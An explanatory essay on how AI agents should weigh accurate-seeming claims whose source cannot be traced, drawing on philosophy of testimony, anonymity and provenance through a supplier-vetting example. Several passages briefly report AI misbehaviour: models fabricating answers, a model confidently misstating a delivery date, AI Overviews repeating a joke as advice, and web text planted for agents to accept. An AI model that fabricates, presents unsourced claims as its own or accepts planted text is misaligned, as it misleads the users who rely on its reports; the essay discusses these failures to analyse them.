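# How AI agents should weigh accurate-seeming claims whose source cannot be traced

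## What an untraceable claim is and how an AI agent meets one

An untraceable claim is a statement with no identifiable author, publisher or record of origin. People have long met such claims in unsigned letters, rumours and old books without a title page. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now meet them too, because much of their work consists of reading what people and other programs wrote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising into 2026. An agent that believed every untraceable claim would pass on hoaxes and jokes, but rejecting them all would make it miss true things that nobody has yet published under a name. It therefore has to decide how far a claim that looks right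 should change its beliefs when it cannot find the source.

For example, a manufacturer might ask an agent to vet a new supplier before signing a contract. The agent searches the web and reads, on a page with no byline or publisher's name, that the supplier's Rotterdam warehouse burned down on 3 March. The supplier does have a warehouse in Rotterdam, the text is tidy, the date is specific, and nothing else on the page is obviously wrong. In a first search, the agent finds no other report of the fire and no denial.

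### Testimony, provenance and credence

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for much more than statements made in court. Elizabeth Fricker's *Testimony* (2004) applies it to any case in which someone gains knowledge or belief by understanding and believing the reports of others, including through books, written records, newspapers and the internet. In this sense, testimony is any statement, spoken or written, by which one party tells another that something is so.

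Whether an unsigned web page counts as testimony depends on the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several. C. A. J. Coady's narrow definition has three conditions. The statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. The speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. The statement must also bear on an open question and be addressed to people who need evidence on it. Under this definition, the agent cannot tell whether the warehouse page is testimony, because the competence condition depends on facts about a writer it cannot find. This makes the definition awkward to use, since the agent has to decide how to treat the sentence either way.

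Jennifer Lackey's definition suits the case better. She separates speaker testimony, which depends on what the speaker reasonably intends to convey, from hearer testimony, which depends on what the hearer reasonably takes the communication to convey. The agent can reasonably take the page to convey that there was a fire, whatever the writer intended. The doctoral thesis *Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility* similarly concludes that an assertion counts as testimony if it has what it takes to produce belief in a hearer, whether or not the speaker is known.

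Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web's main standards body, W3C, defines it for data in general as information about the people, things and activities involved in producing an item, which readers can use to judge the item's quality and trustworthiness. A source label is only the text or metadata that names a claim's supposed maker, such as a byline, a web address or a line that reads "Source: Reuters". The label is itself a claim that anyone can type, so it can be false.

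Credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and an agent expresses it through the odds it states and the actions it picks. The prior is the credence the agent held before it opened the page. Few warehouses burn down in any given week, so the prior for the Rotterdam fire is low. How far one unsigned page should raise the agent's credence depends on how much more likely such a page is if there was a fire than if there was none. An agent has good calibration when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about seven in ten of the claims it puts at 0.7 are true.

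Discounting a report means letting it change the agent's confidence less than the same report from a trusted source would. A notice from the Rotterdam fire service might make the agent nearly certain, while the unsigned page might take it only part of the way. Discounting does not mean believing the opposite, and an agent would need a further reason, such as a sign that the writer habitually lies, to become more confident after reading the page that the warehouse was standing.

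### What the agent knows and what it merely has in front of it

The core of an agent is a language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers make one by building a network of simple processing units and feeding it billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. The result is a very large set of numbers, not a collection of documents labelled by author. Developers then turn the model into an agent by adding tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, along with the code that connects them to the model. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* emphasizes what an agent does: it makes plans, adapts as it goes, and acts on its surroundings, for example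 by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents.

An AI agent can draw an answer from its training or from its context, meaning the text it has when it answers: the user's request, the pages it has opened, and the results of its searches. It can name the capital of France from training alone. But if its training ended in February, it can only answer a question about a fire on 3 March from the context, and if the context doesn't mention the fire, it can either admit ignorance or make something up. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) point out in *Whose Facts Win?* that models that must rely on their training often fabricate, which is why developers have them fetch documents first. Some of those documents, however, are out of date or false.

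The study by Schuster and co-workers also illustrates what a source looks like to a model. It uses pairs of tables that disagree about one attribute of an invented person, building or company, so nothing from the model's training can settle the disagreement.

Schuster and colleagues attributed each table to an invented newspaper, a government office, a private person or a social media handle such as @GrantedMortal7505, and in some trials they labelled one table only "No source available". The model receives a source as a few words next to other text, and it can't examine the newsroom or office behind them unless it searches for more information.

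### Five ways for a source to be missing

Some claims only seem untraceable. In *Anonymous Assertions*, Goldberg (2013) imagines a woman who publishes a book with her name on the cover, which her readers never look at. She is not anonymous, even though they haven't seen her name. An agent that reads a two-line search result without opening the page, or without following the page's "About" link, is in the same position as those readers and should look for the source.

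Goldberg calls a writer anonymous relative to an audience when nobody in that audience is in a position to learn who produced the message, the writer can reasonably expect this to last, and both are true because the writer's identity is in some way hidden. Paterson (2020), in *Sincerely, Anonymous*, thinks the audience's ignorance is the wrong place to start. If two people in a dark, loud club shout their names at each other and neither hears, they fail to identify each other, but nobody is hiding. Paterson keeps the word for speech whose audience someone *intentionally* blocks from identifying the speaker. Both ideas are useful to an agent, because its ignorance of the source limits what it can check, and any intention to hide the source affects what the missing name is evidence of.

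Suppose first that the author of the warehouse page is hiding. The author may be a night-shift worker afraid of being fired or a rival bidder who wants the contract. Paterson observes that a hidden author invites the questions why, by whom and to what end. An agent can partly answer these by checking what else is on the site, when the domain was registered, and who would gain if the buyer were scared off. But it learns only what the page reveals about the author, so it cannot connect the statement to anything else that person has said or done.

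A stable pseudonym gives an agent much more to check. If the page belongs to "HarbourWatcher", who has posted about port accidents for six years, the agent can go through the old posts and count how many of the accidents happened. It may even be able to write to the account and ask how the poster knows. Paterson treats pseudonyms as partial anonymity, because readers can connect everything done under the name but nothing done outside it. So the agent can estimate how reliable HarbourWatcher has been without learning whether HarbourWatcher works for a competitor. Some pseudonyms are also hard to recognize. Mary Ann Evans wrote as "George Eliot" to conceal her gender, and readers couldn't tell from such an ordinary name that it was a pseudonym. An agent could easily mistake a modern equivalent for a real name.

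Newspapers often quote officials who ask not to be named. The newspaper knows who the source is, and the agent can examine the newspaper's record and corrections, the named reporter, and whatever the article reveals about the official's post. Paterson cites the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, which lets journalists withhold a source's name but not replace it with a false one, so the audience at least knows that the name is missing. Knowing who someone is does not mean vouching for them, however. Goldberg mentions that an internet provider may know who is behind a pseudonym, but the provider has not checked what that person wrote.

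Sometimes the author's name was lost by accident. The warehouse page might be a copy of a signed item in a local paper that lost its byline when a program scraped the text. Paterson's examples are ancient texts whose authors wrote openly, and she notes that "author unknown" often suits them better than "anonymous". The agent may be able to find the original by searching for a distinctive phrase, trying the same search in Dutch, or looking for an archived copy. If it does, it has an ordinary signed report to assess. If the original no longer exists, the agent still has no reason to suspect that someone wanted to avoid answering for the claim.

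An untraceable claim is most misleading when it appears to name its source. Suppose the same sentence appears under the heading "Port of Rotterdam Authority, incident notice", at a web address with no visible tie to the port. The label may be honest, or it may be an impersonation meant to make readers think they have identified the speaker. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how agents record their evidence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort such records by how they came about. The software running the agent may log a link to the evidence directly, a person or model may infer the link afterwards, or the agent may merely declare it, as when it generates a citation. They rank declared links weakest because a citation need not support the claim it accompanies. A heading that anyone could have typed deserves no more trust than such a citation. The agent's best option is to check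 the port authority's own site or ask the authority.

Someone hiding their identity may have written the bare page in the example, or the page may be a copy that lost its byline. The page itself doesn't show which, so an agent will often have to keep both possibilities open while it looks for more evidence.

### How such claims arrive

An AI agent is most obviously exposed to untraceable claims through web pages. In *The SMeL Test*, a benchmark of media literacy for language models, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) note that older systems mostly fetched text from small, vetted collections, whereas browsing assistants now fetch it from anywhere on the open web. Shortly after Google released its AI Overviews, the feature advised people to put glue on pizza, apparently because the underlying model had treated a joke on the forum Reddit as serious advice. Ahdritz and Kleiman class text from an "Unknown"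 source with fan fiction and hold that an assistant looking for facts should ignore both. That rule is defensible for the documents they generated, which are rambling and conspiratorial as well as unsigned, but it is much less clear that it holds for a sober, specific page like the one about the warehouse, where only the name is missing.

The same claim can also come from a tool. A database of supplier risks might return a row with the firm's name, the word "fire" and a date, but no field for where the entry came from. The agent's log won't show how the report of the fire got into the database, though it can feel like a source because it records exactly which tool the agent called and what came back. Messages from other agents have the same weakness. If the vetting agent hands the search to a helper and gets back the line "warehouse destroyed 3 March, confirmed", it knows who sent the message,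 but the helper may have read only the unsigned page.

Saved notes can also lose their sources over time. An agent that wrote "Rotterdam site lost" into its memory last week may find the note today without the page that prompted it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a related failure, in which every record in an agent's memory is accurate but the agent still goes wrong because the reasons behind a stored verdict no longer hold. A model can also repeat a claim it learned in training, with no document to point to.

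For all these routes, Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support. A tool output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false note in memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. So even a complete log of what the agent read would not show that it had good reason to believe there was a fire.

### Three decisions about one warehouse

The agent must decide separately what to believe about the warehouse page, whether to act on it, and what to tell the user. The first decision is about credence, and the evidence alone should settle it. The second also depends on what is at stake. Calling the supplier to ask about the fire takes a few minutes, so even a slight credence can justify it. A fairly high credence might not justify cancelling the contract because of one unsigned page, since the manufacturer could lose a good supplier.

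The agent has to decide separately what to tell the user, because the user may know things that the agent does not, such as that a colleague visited the site in April. The agent could leave out the fire, report it and say that the only source is an unsigned page, or state without qualification that the warehouse burned down on 3 March. In the last case, the agent would appear to be the source, and the user would have no way of knowing that the claim came from an unsigned page.

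## Whether a hearer needs a reason to trust an unknown speaker

An agent that has just opened the warehouse page knows nothing about whoever wrote it. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer in that position may believe what she is told. Some hold that she may believe a stranger only if she already has some reason to think the stranger reliable. Others hold that she may believe the stranger unless she has some reason not to. The two policies usually lead to the same result when the hearer knows the speaker well, but to different results when she knows nothing about the speaker, as with an untraceable claim.

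Both camps use the word "defeater" for a reason to think that a report is false or its source unreliable. If a port worker tells the agent that the warehouse is standing, the agent has a defeater for the page. It loses that defeater if it learns that the worker meant a different building.

Three cases recur in this debate. In one, a traveller in a new country asks a man on the street for directions, and he tells her that her hotel is three blocks down the road. In another, she reads a post by an anonymous blogger on a website she knows nothing about. In the third, from Jennifer Lackey, a passer-by sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and reads in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. It is difficult to find a rule that explains both why many philosophers would believe the man on the street and why many would not believe the notebook.

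### Hume, Fricker and the demand for reasons

In 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume traced people's trust in reports to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and to the way facts usually match what witnesses say, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a report if and only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable, those reasons do not ultimately come from testimony, and she has no undefeated defeater.

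Global reductionists find the positive reasons in the hearer's whole record of testimony. People have mostly told her the truth, so this claim is probably true too. By this reasoning, the traveller can believe the man on the street. Taken literally, it also justifies believing the blogger, since blog posts are testimony, even though reductionists usually cite the blogger as a warning against gullibility. It doesn't justify believing the notebook, because evidence that humans are honest isn't evidence that aliens are.

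C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody can build up a track record for testimony without relying on testimony. If I ask Bill to confirm what Alice says, I then need Carly to vouch for Bill, so I either go round in a circle or never finish. Checking everything in person would avoid the circle, but nobody has time to confirm much of history or medicine that way. James Van Cleve replies that he has verified thousands of reports himself, from the existence of the Grand Canyon to beer in the fridge. He thinks the number of successful checks matters, however small a share of all testimony they cover. This deals with the circularity but leaves a sampling problem. Elizabeth Fricker points out that the reliability of testimony varies, and people who are reliable about their own taste in music may be much less so about politics. Van Cleve's successful checks are therefore weak evidence about testimony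 on subjects he has never checked.

Fricker is a local reductionist. She thinks a hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject and on this occasion, but doesn't need to survey testimony in general. Her rule excludes trusting the notebook and, unless the reader knows something more, the blogger. Unfortunately, it also seems to exclude trusting the man on the street, about whom the traveller knows next to nothing. Tim Kenyon defends local reductionism by arguing that the situation can supply reasons even when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. For example, the man had little to gain by lying and could easily have said that he didn't know. This seems right, but it makes the view more permissive than it first looked, because some anonymous posts also appear in situations where people rarely lie.

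### Reid, Coady and Burge on the right to believe

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, disagreed with him, arguing in 1764 that trust does not come from experience. If it did, Reid argued, it would grow as a child's experience grew, but small children believe nearly everything, and experience teaches them to believe less. He concluded that nature gives people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear.

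His successors, the non-reductionists, hold that a hearer needs no positive reasons to trust a speaker. She has a presumptive right to believe what the speaker says unless she has a reason for doubt that has not itself been defeated (an "undefeated defeater"). In Tyler Burge's version, this right covers anything she can understand that someone presents as true. She does not have to be able to explain why she may rely on it, just as she can rely on her eyes without a theory of vision.

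Burge argues that hearers have a right to trust intelligible statements because such statements come from rational beings, and reason is a guide to truth. Coady argues that we could work out a Martian language only by assuming that the Martians' words mostly fit the things around them, so any speech we can understand must be generally reliable. Peter Graham answers Coady with an imaginary people who are honest and understand one another perfectly, but whose faulty memories give them mostly false beliefs about anything out of sight. Burge's argument has a similar problem, since it would work just as well in a world where most speakers were wrong, and it is hard to believe that hearers there would have the same right to trust them.

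The presumptive right to believe a speaker covers the man on the street, but it also covers the blogger and the notebook, and its opponents think this refutes it. Some defenders accept the result and say that refusing without cause to believe people is also a vice. Green supports them with the analogy of someone who suddenly finds herself in a strange room and seems to see objects through a window. She may believe her eyes even though she can't rule out that the window is a screen showing something far away, and by the same reasoning a reader may believe the notebook. The analogy will persuade only those who are already willing to trust the window. In a wholly unfamiliar place, it may be wiser to withhold belief in both cases.

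Graham's own position is more useful to an agent that works with credences. He thinks a speaker's word very easily supplies *some* justification, but he leaves open whether it supplies enough for belief. An anonymous post would then be some evidence for its claim, but wouldn't settle whether the claim is true.

### Lackey's division of the work

Hybrid views combine parts of both positions. Fricker exempts young children from her demand for reasons, since a three-year-old cannot have checked her parents' track record. On Lackey's view, the hearer needs only enough positive reasons to make trusting the speaker not irrational, but the speaker must also be reliable.

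The traveller is therefore justified in believing the man on the street, provided that he is in fact reliable. The reader of the notebook isn't justified in believing it, because she has no reason even to think that it is in English or that its author wasn't being ironic. Belief in the blogger's claims may or may not be justified, depending on what the site reveals and whether the blogger is reliable. Lackey's rule gives the verdicts that most people want, but half of it requires the speaker to be reliable. An unknown writer's reliability may determine whether a belief was justified, but it can't guide a hearer who has no way to check it.

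### Whether the hearer would have noticed

Fricker once described the presumptive right as "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Goldberg illustrates the worry with a character named Polyanna, who never considers that anyone might be lying or mistaken. Suppose Erika tells her something true, and there is no defeater, meaning no good reason to doubt the claim. Polyanna then has a presumptive right to believe Erika, but she would have believed her just as readily if there had been good reason to doubt her.

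Goldberg and David Henderson therefore require the hearer to be counterfactually sensitive to defeaters, meaning that if something had been wrong, she would have noticed and responded. She can meet this condition without finding any problems, and perhaps without deliberately looking for them, since Goldberg thinks an unconscious check for conflicts with her other beliefs could be enough. Fricker doubts that anyone who accepts the condition still believes in a presumptive right. That looks mostly like a dispute about labels, and the condition is a good one for AI agents either way, because developers can test it. They can show an agent the warehouse page with an impossible date in it and see whether the agent still reports the fire.

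Psychologists have found that people are bad at telling when a speaker is lying. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, cites Bond and DePaulo's review of 384 research samples, in which people's accuracy was within a few points of 50%, the rate they would get by guessing. Critics of reductionism conclude that if hearers had to spot unreliable speakers, they would have very little justified belief. But the experiments mostly test whether people can read fidgeting, eye movements and tone of voice. Herbert concedes that they don't test whether people notice that a report conflicts with what they know, the kind of check an agent can run on a web page.

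Herbert has a more original argument against monitoring, which is that it is redundant when most speakers tell the truth. Most do, he says, because liars face resentment and exclusion and because most people would feel ashamed of lying. If 90 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, someone who wants red marbles can pick blindfolded. In the same way, a hearer surrounded by honest people can form mostly true beliefs by trusting everyone.

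Herbert mentions 57% as a generous figure for human lie detection. Suppose that a hearer correctly sorts 57% of true reports and 57% of false ones, and that 90% of all reports are true. If she believes every report, 90% of her new beliefs are true. If she believes only the reports that pass her check, about 92% are true, but she rejects 43% of the true reports. When only half of all reports are true, neither policy works well, since 50% of her new beliefs are true if she trusts everyone and 57% if she checks. If she could sort 90% of each kind correctly, 90% of the reports she accepted would be true even then.

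Herbert considers the reply that monitoring is justified because it is *more* reliable than blind trust, but he rejects being more reliable as a standard for knowledge. A developer who mainly wants an accurate agent has no reason to reject it. Herbert also says that a method's reliability depends on its surroundings, and an agent on the open web can't assume that nine in ten of the claims it finds are true, because some were put there for an agent to accept.

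### A speaker who is reliable and a text without an author

Indian philosophers had a closely related dispute more than a thousand years before Hume. The Nyāya school defined testimony as the assertion of a trustworthy person, meaning someone who knows the matter and wants to convey it faithfully. *Our epistemic dependence on others* (Picascia 2023) explains that, on this view, the hearer doesn't need to know that the speaker is trustworthy. She gains knowledge just by understanding him, as long as he is in fact trustworthy and nothing counts against what he says. An untrustworthy speaker's words resemble testimony but don't qualify as it.

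Buddhist philosophers thought the hearer needed more than this. Dignāga, in the sixth century, held that she must first infer the speaker's credibility, probably from other statements of his that she has verified. A century later Dharmakīrti argued that even this was not enough, since people can fake their manner, and someone who was right before may now be wrong or lying. He held that unless she can confirm the claim independently, she can infer from a statement only what the speaker means to express.

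The Nyāya philosopher Jayanta replied with two examples. A patient who refused every medicine until she had verified the prescription would stay sick longer. A student who doubted each statement in a book until someone proved it would never finish the book. Jayanta accepted that real counterevidence should make people stop and check, but he thought the mere possibility of error should not, especially in everyday matters where people soon learn the truth. But his examples support trust in general better than they support trusting an unknown speaker, since the patient at least knows that she is talking to a doctor.

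The Mīmāṃsā school started from language instead of the speaker, holding that language has a natural power to convey knowledge (Freschi 2017, *There is only “Philosophy”*). Kumārila, writing in the seventh century, argued that any clear awareness should be trusted until something overrides it, because otherwise each awareness would need another to confirm it, without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*, he combined this with a separate claim about the Vedas, the scriptures whose authority his school defended. Human statements are open to correction because people can lie or be mistaken, but he believed the Vedas are eternal and have no author, so no author's faults could count against them.

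The same argument doesn't extend to an unsigned web page, even if nobody can point to a fault in its author. It depends on there being no author, and the warehouse page has one whom the agent can't find. That author may be a liar even if nobody ever learns the name. The missing name also makes it less reassuring when a search for defeaters finds none, because knowing the author would have given the agent its best chance of finding one. Some Mīmāṃsā philosophers, the followers of Prabhākara, were themselves wary of ordinary speech. They thought that suspicion about a human speaker interrupts the natural power of language, so the hearer must first infer that the speaker is reliable.

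An agent could still adopt Kumārila's general rule of crediting what seems clear until something overrides it, since that rule does not depend on his view of the Vedas. It would then have roughly the presumptive right that Reid and Burge defend. But it should remember that people sometimes leave their names off a text to make it look more authoritative. In *Goldberg and the problem of Anonymous Assertions*, a blog post on these Indian theories, Freschi (2013) suggests that human authors of sacred texts might have hidden their authorship for this reason, because a signed scripture would have had only its author's authority.

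### What each view permits in the warehouse case

A global reductionist would ask for a first-hand record of testimony turning out true, and the agent has little of one, since nearly everything it learned in training came from other people's text. It can run a piece of code from a forum to see whether it works, but it has never checked a report by opening a fridge or visiting a port. Coady's objection is therefore more serious for the agent than for Van Cleve.

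A local reductionist would tell the agent not to believe the report of the fire until it finds some reason to trust this page. The reason could come from context, such as a dozen other port notices on the same site that the agent could confirm. A non-reductionist would let the agent believe the report straight away unless it had a defeater. Whether it has one depends partly on the failed search, which is a reason for doubt if the fire happened a month ago and local papers normally cover such fires, but means very little if the fire happened an hour ago. Goldberg and Henderson would add that the agent must be able to notice defeaters, for instance that the supplier sold the building in January.

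Lackey would probably accept the supplier's real Rotterdam address as a slight positive reason. The belief would then be justified only if the writer is in fact reliable, which the agent can't tell. Similarly, on the Nyāya view, the agent may already know about the fire if the writer is trustworthy, but it doesn't know that it knows, and it would have to check before making an expensive decision based on the claim.

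These views are mostly about whether to believe a claim, but an agent can give it a credence of 0.3 and keep looking. This narrows the gap between them, because reductionists and non-reductionists can both accept that the page should raise the agent's credence somewhat. They still disagree about the agent's starting estimate of how reliable unknown sources are, which Bayesian models of testimony make explicit. Non-reductionists would grant a favourable estimate by default, while reductionists want evidence for it. Reductionists have the better case on the open web, because the strongest arguments for default trust appeal to honest dispositions and to norms that punish lying, and these are stronger in some places than in others. An agent needs some evidence of how strong they are where it is reading.

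### When a program wrote the page

Honest dispositions and fear of disgrace are also traits of people, and a program may have written the warehouse page. Philosophers disagree about whether machine-written text is testimony. *AI assertion*, a journal article on whether AI systems can perform speech acts, holds that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and those who deal with it can sanction it. Even if some chatbots meet both requirements, an unknown program that wrote an unsigned page fails the second, because nobody can sanction it.

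Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present language models can't assert anything. A cooperative speaker is disposed to take the hearer's purpose into account and get things right for her, which Almotahari counts as a form of respect. Anyone who shows us that respect in a joint activity is owed respect in return. Almotahari argues that we owe language models no respect, so they can't be showing it to us. The weak point is the moral premise that we owe them none, which people who think some AI systems deserve consideration will reject. Almotahari allows that people might still learn from a model as they do from a reliable clock.

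On the other side, Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement should stop being an assertion when a computer makes it, given that passengers learn the same thing from it. Green makes a similar point about an automated call from a credit card company. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) defends "technological testimony" that is not modelled on human speakers. But passengers trust the airport loudspeaker because they know it belongs to the airport. They would have much less reason to act on the same announcement if it came from a stray loudspeaker in a car park.

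*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the argument that models inherit human honesty because they learn from text that mostly honest people wrote. Human practice supports a model's output only if the corrections that kept the original text accurate survive selection and training. The paper predicts that general patterns of the practice will survive more consistently than the identity of sources, their provenance or the reasons to doubt their claims. If so, a generated notice about a fire would sound like testimony but lack much of what lets readers check testimony. This prediction is plausible but has not yet been tested.

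The lack of a motive to lie is not much reason to trust a program either. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training incentives can produce output that resembles deception without any intention behind it. Its example is a model with no access to tracking data that tells a customer her package will arrive on Tuesday. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models monitor their own errors at all. That claim is too broad for agents that look things up before they answer, but a reader can't tell whether the program that wrote an unsigned page did so.

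To a reader who knows nothing about its origin, a machine-written page is more like the aliens' notebook than the man on the street. She can understand the words, but she doesn't know whether whatever produced them was aiming at the truth. Her one advantage over the finder of the notebook is that researchers have measured how often particular models get things wrong. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) notes that we ask whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest, and an agent could treat a known model's output the same way. But an agent reading the warehouse page doesn't know which model to look up, or whether a model was involved. The more likely it is that no person wrote or checked the page, the less the agent should rely on a presumption of human honesty.

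## What is lost when nobody answers for a claim

Suppose a person did write the warehouse page. Fear of disgrace helps keep people honest when they speak under their own names, but a writer nobody can find has little reason to fear it. Goldberg concludes from this that a reader can be wrong to believe an unsigned claim even if she could rightly have believed it from the author face to face.

### The promise behind a signed claim

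Goldberg begins by assuming that ordinary assertion comes with a rule: people should state something only if they are in a good enough position to know it. Philosophers disagree about how good that position must be, with some requiring knowledge and others adequate evidence. His argument works either way, because it requires only that competent speakers know the rule and know that others know it. This is why "How do you know?" is a normal question, and why it would be strange to shrug and carry on when asked. So anyone who says that the warehouse burned down also conveys a kind of promise that she is in a position to know.

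The promise alone doesn't entitle the hearer to believe there is a fire. On a cautious view, she may conclude only that the speaker accepts a duty to speak from knowledge. Angus Ross goes further, giving her a presumptive right to assume that the speaker has met that duty, but she must still be able to notice reasons for doubt. Goldberg argues that the hearer normally relies on the pressure on the speaker and on her own checks, and that anonymity weakens both.

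The pressure on a speaker to be accurate increases with the severity of the consequences and with her chance of being found out. This pressure works only if she knows about both. Readers of the *New York Times* trust reporters they have never heard of, largely because the paper has a reputation to lose and hires and edits accordingly. In private life, people may stop trusting a careless speaker, leave her out of decisions or end the friendship. But if a writer has almost no chance of being found out, even a severe penalty puts little pressure on her.

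Goldberg lists four kinds of information that a hearer can use to check a claim. In the case of the warehouse fire, the stranger on the quay and the unsigned page would differ on each as follows.

| What the hearer can check | A stranger on the quay | The unsigned page |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | Appearance and manner, perhaps a port uniform | Only what the text gives away, such as anger or incoherence |
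| The act of telling | Confidence or hesitation, and an answer to "How do you know?" | The tone of the text, with nobody to question |
| The content | Whether the claim is plausible and fits what the hearer knows | The same |
| The context | The place, the time and who else is listening | Often unclear, including whether anyone monitors the site |

A reader can still judge an anonymous claim by its content, and sometimes that is enough. An expert can often spot someone faking expertise, and some claims are so hard to get even roughly right that whoever made them probably knew the subject. A long report also gives a reader more details to compare with each other and with what she already knows. The warehouse page offers little such evidence, because anyone can look up the supplier's address and add a date.

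Philosophers often use a conversation with a stranger to illustrate how much hearers depend on speakers, but Goldberg points out that readers of anonymous claims usually depend even more on the writer. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions learns something about him as he talks. Goldberg mentions nervousness and a failure to meet her eyes, the kind of cue that people read badly in lie-detection experiments. Her real advantage is that she can ask him how he knows, and perhaps find him again if he was wrong.

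His argument also depends on the anonymous writer knowing that nobody will hold her responsible, and on the reader knowing that she knows this. The reader therefore has what Goldberg calls "generic grounds for skepticism" about all anonymous claims, although specific evidence for a claim can outweigh these grounds. Even scrupulous people may check themselves less and exaggerate more when nobody can trace what they say. In a related 2012 study, Lelkes and colleagues found that complete anonymity made people's reports about themselves less accurate. According to The Psychologist, they warned that promising students anonymity may make them feel free to answer half-heartedly, though they were cautious about extending the finding to confidential face-to-face interviews.

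Suppose a port worker who saw the fire tells one buyer about it in person and posts the same words online without her name. A second buyer, just as well informed as the first, reads the post. On Goldberg's view, the first buyer may be entitled to believe her while the second is not, even though the worker knows just as much in both cases. He argues that anonymous assertions no longer convey the authority that would justify outright belief, and concedes that this is perhaps his most controversial claim. An agent that works with credences doesn't have to accept it. The agent can treat the missing accountability as one less reason to trust the post, and still let the post raise its credence that the fire happened.

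### Fear also silences honest witnesses

Wikipedia provides some evidence that missing accountability matters in practice. Frost-Arnold, in *Trustworthiness and Truth*, cites one study in which 4% of edits were vandalism and anonymous users had made 97% of the vandalizing edits. In another study, unregistered users contributed about 31% of page versions. If both figures held for the same set of edits, about one anonymous edit in eight would be vandalism, compared with about one in 600 from registered users. Anonymity would then be strong evidence of vandalism, though most anonymous edits would not be vandalism. The studies don't show that anonymity makes people behave worse, since vandals may just not bother to register. But a reader deciding how far to trust an edit can use the correlation whatever its cause.

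Frost-Arnold doubts that more accountability would always leave people better informed, because the fear of punishment silences honest people too. In Mexico, people trying to silence social networks have murdered citizen journalists who reported on the drug cartels. In Egypt, women can report street harassment anonymously to HarassMap, a site that maps the incidents. If these people had to give their names, many of their true reports would never appear. She adds that anonymity lets threatened people point out others' errors, and that it can keep readers from dismissing a woman's report because they see her as emotional. She accepts that it also protects harassers, and thinks it may bring no net benefit on sites without norms of civility.

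Frost-Arnold's argument is about what a whole community learns, whereas Goldberg's is about what one reader may believe. Both can be right, because anonymity can bring in true reports that nobody would otherwise make while lowering the average reliability of what people post. Frost-Arnold's examples suggest that it is useful to ask whether an honest witness would have had a reason to hide. A large warehouse fire is visible from the road, and neighbours could report it under their own names without much risk, so a hidden author is slightly odd. If the page said instead that the supplier had bribed a fire inspector, an honest insider would have good reason to stay anonymous, and the missing name would count against the claim much less.

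Liars can also exploit readers' sympathy for people in danger. In 2011 a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus* described the life of Amina Arraf, a lesbian Syrian-American, during the Syrian uprising. As Frost-Arnold recounts, Western reporters celebrated her as a hero, and thousands campaigned for her release after a post said that armed men had kidnapped her. The author was Tom MacMaster, an American man living in Edinburgh. The content had seemed plausible to readers far away. The doubts came from a gay Syrian who also wrote under a pseudonym, Daniel Nassar. He asked Syrian lesbians about her and found nobody who knew her. Bloggers and journalists then took about six days to connect MacMaster to the blog through property records, IP addresses and photographs.

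Anonymous writers face some pressure because a determined investigator can sometimes identify them. But Frost-Arnold argues that if surprising claims attract investigators, writers who need to stay hidden will avoid making them, including some that are true and important.

### When someone else answers for the source

A reader doesn't always need to know who a speaker is if somebody who does know will answer for what she says. In this arrangement, which Goldberg calls a "security wall", a person or group keeps the speaker's identity secret, lets through only the speakers or claims that deserve it, and takes responsibility for those claims. A newspaper that quotes an unnamed official can work this way. If the official is wrong, the newspaper's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to check first.

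Readers can judge an anonymous claim better if the newspaper explains why it withheld the source's name. In *If you're changing practices around naming sources, tell your audience*, Trusting News advises newsrooms to say why they granted anonymity and what safeguards they used, instead of just writing "anonymous source". In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 82% of US adults said that journalists may sometimes use anonymous sources, but 67% would allow it only in special cases.

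Goldberg's other model is Wikipedia, where nobody vouches for an anonymous edit but anyone can correct it. This protects readers only if enough people visit a page and have had time to fix its mistakes. As far as the agent can tell, the warehouse page has neither protection, since no editor vouches for it and it has no edit history. If a known newspaper had published the same sentence and attributed it to "a port employee who asked not to be named", the agent could hold the newspaper responsible. A site that automatically republishes other people's text would add little accountability, because its owner may never have read the claim.

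### When the author hid nothing

If the warehouse page is a copy that lost its byline, the reporter who wrote it was never anonymous in Goldberg's sense. She signed her story knowing that her editor and neighbours could blame her for mistakes, and a later copying error couldn't change how carefully she had worked.

Half of his argument therefore fails here. The reporter was under the usual pressure, so the missing name gives no reason to suspect carelessness or deceit. But the agent still can't check her record, ask her how she knows or see where the story first appeared. It is as hard for the agent to assess the claim as if she had withheld her name on purpose. Nobody may have checked the copy against the original either, and a program that dropped the byline could also have dropped the words "in a training exercise".

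Paterson points out that when writers hide openly, for instance by wearing a mask or announcing that they won't give a name, the audience can adjust its credence. A page gives no such signal if it has lost its byline or if its author hid quietly. If the agent can't tell which happened, it should discount the page more than one known to have lost its byline, but less than one whose author is known to be hiding. The size of the discount depends on how often each happens on sites of that kind.

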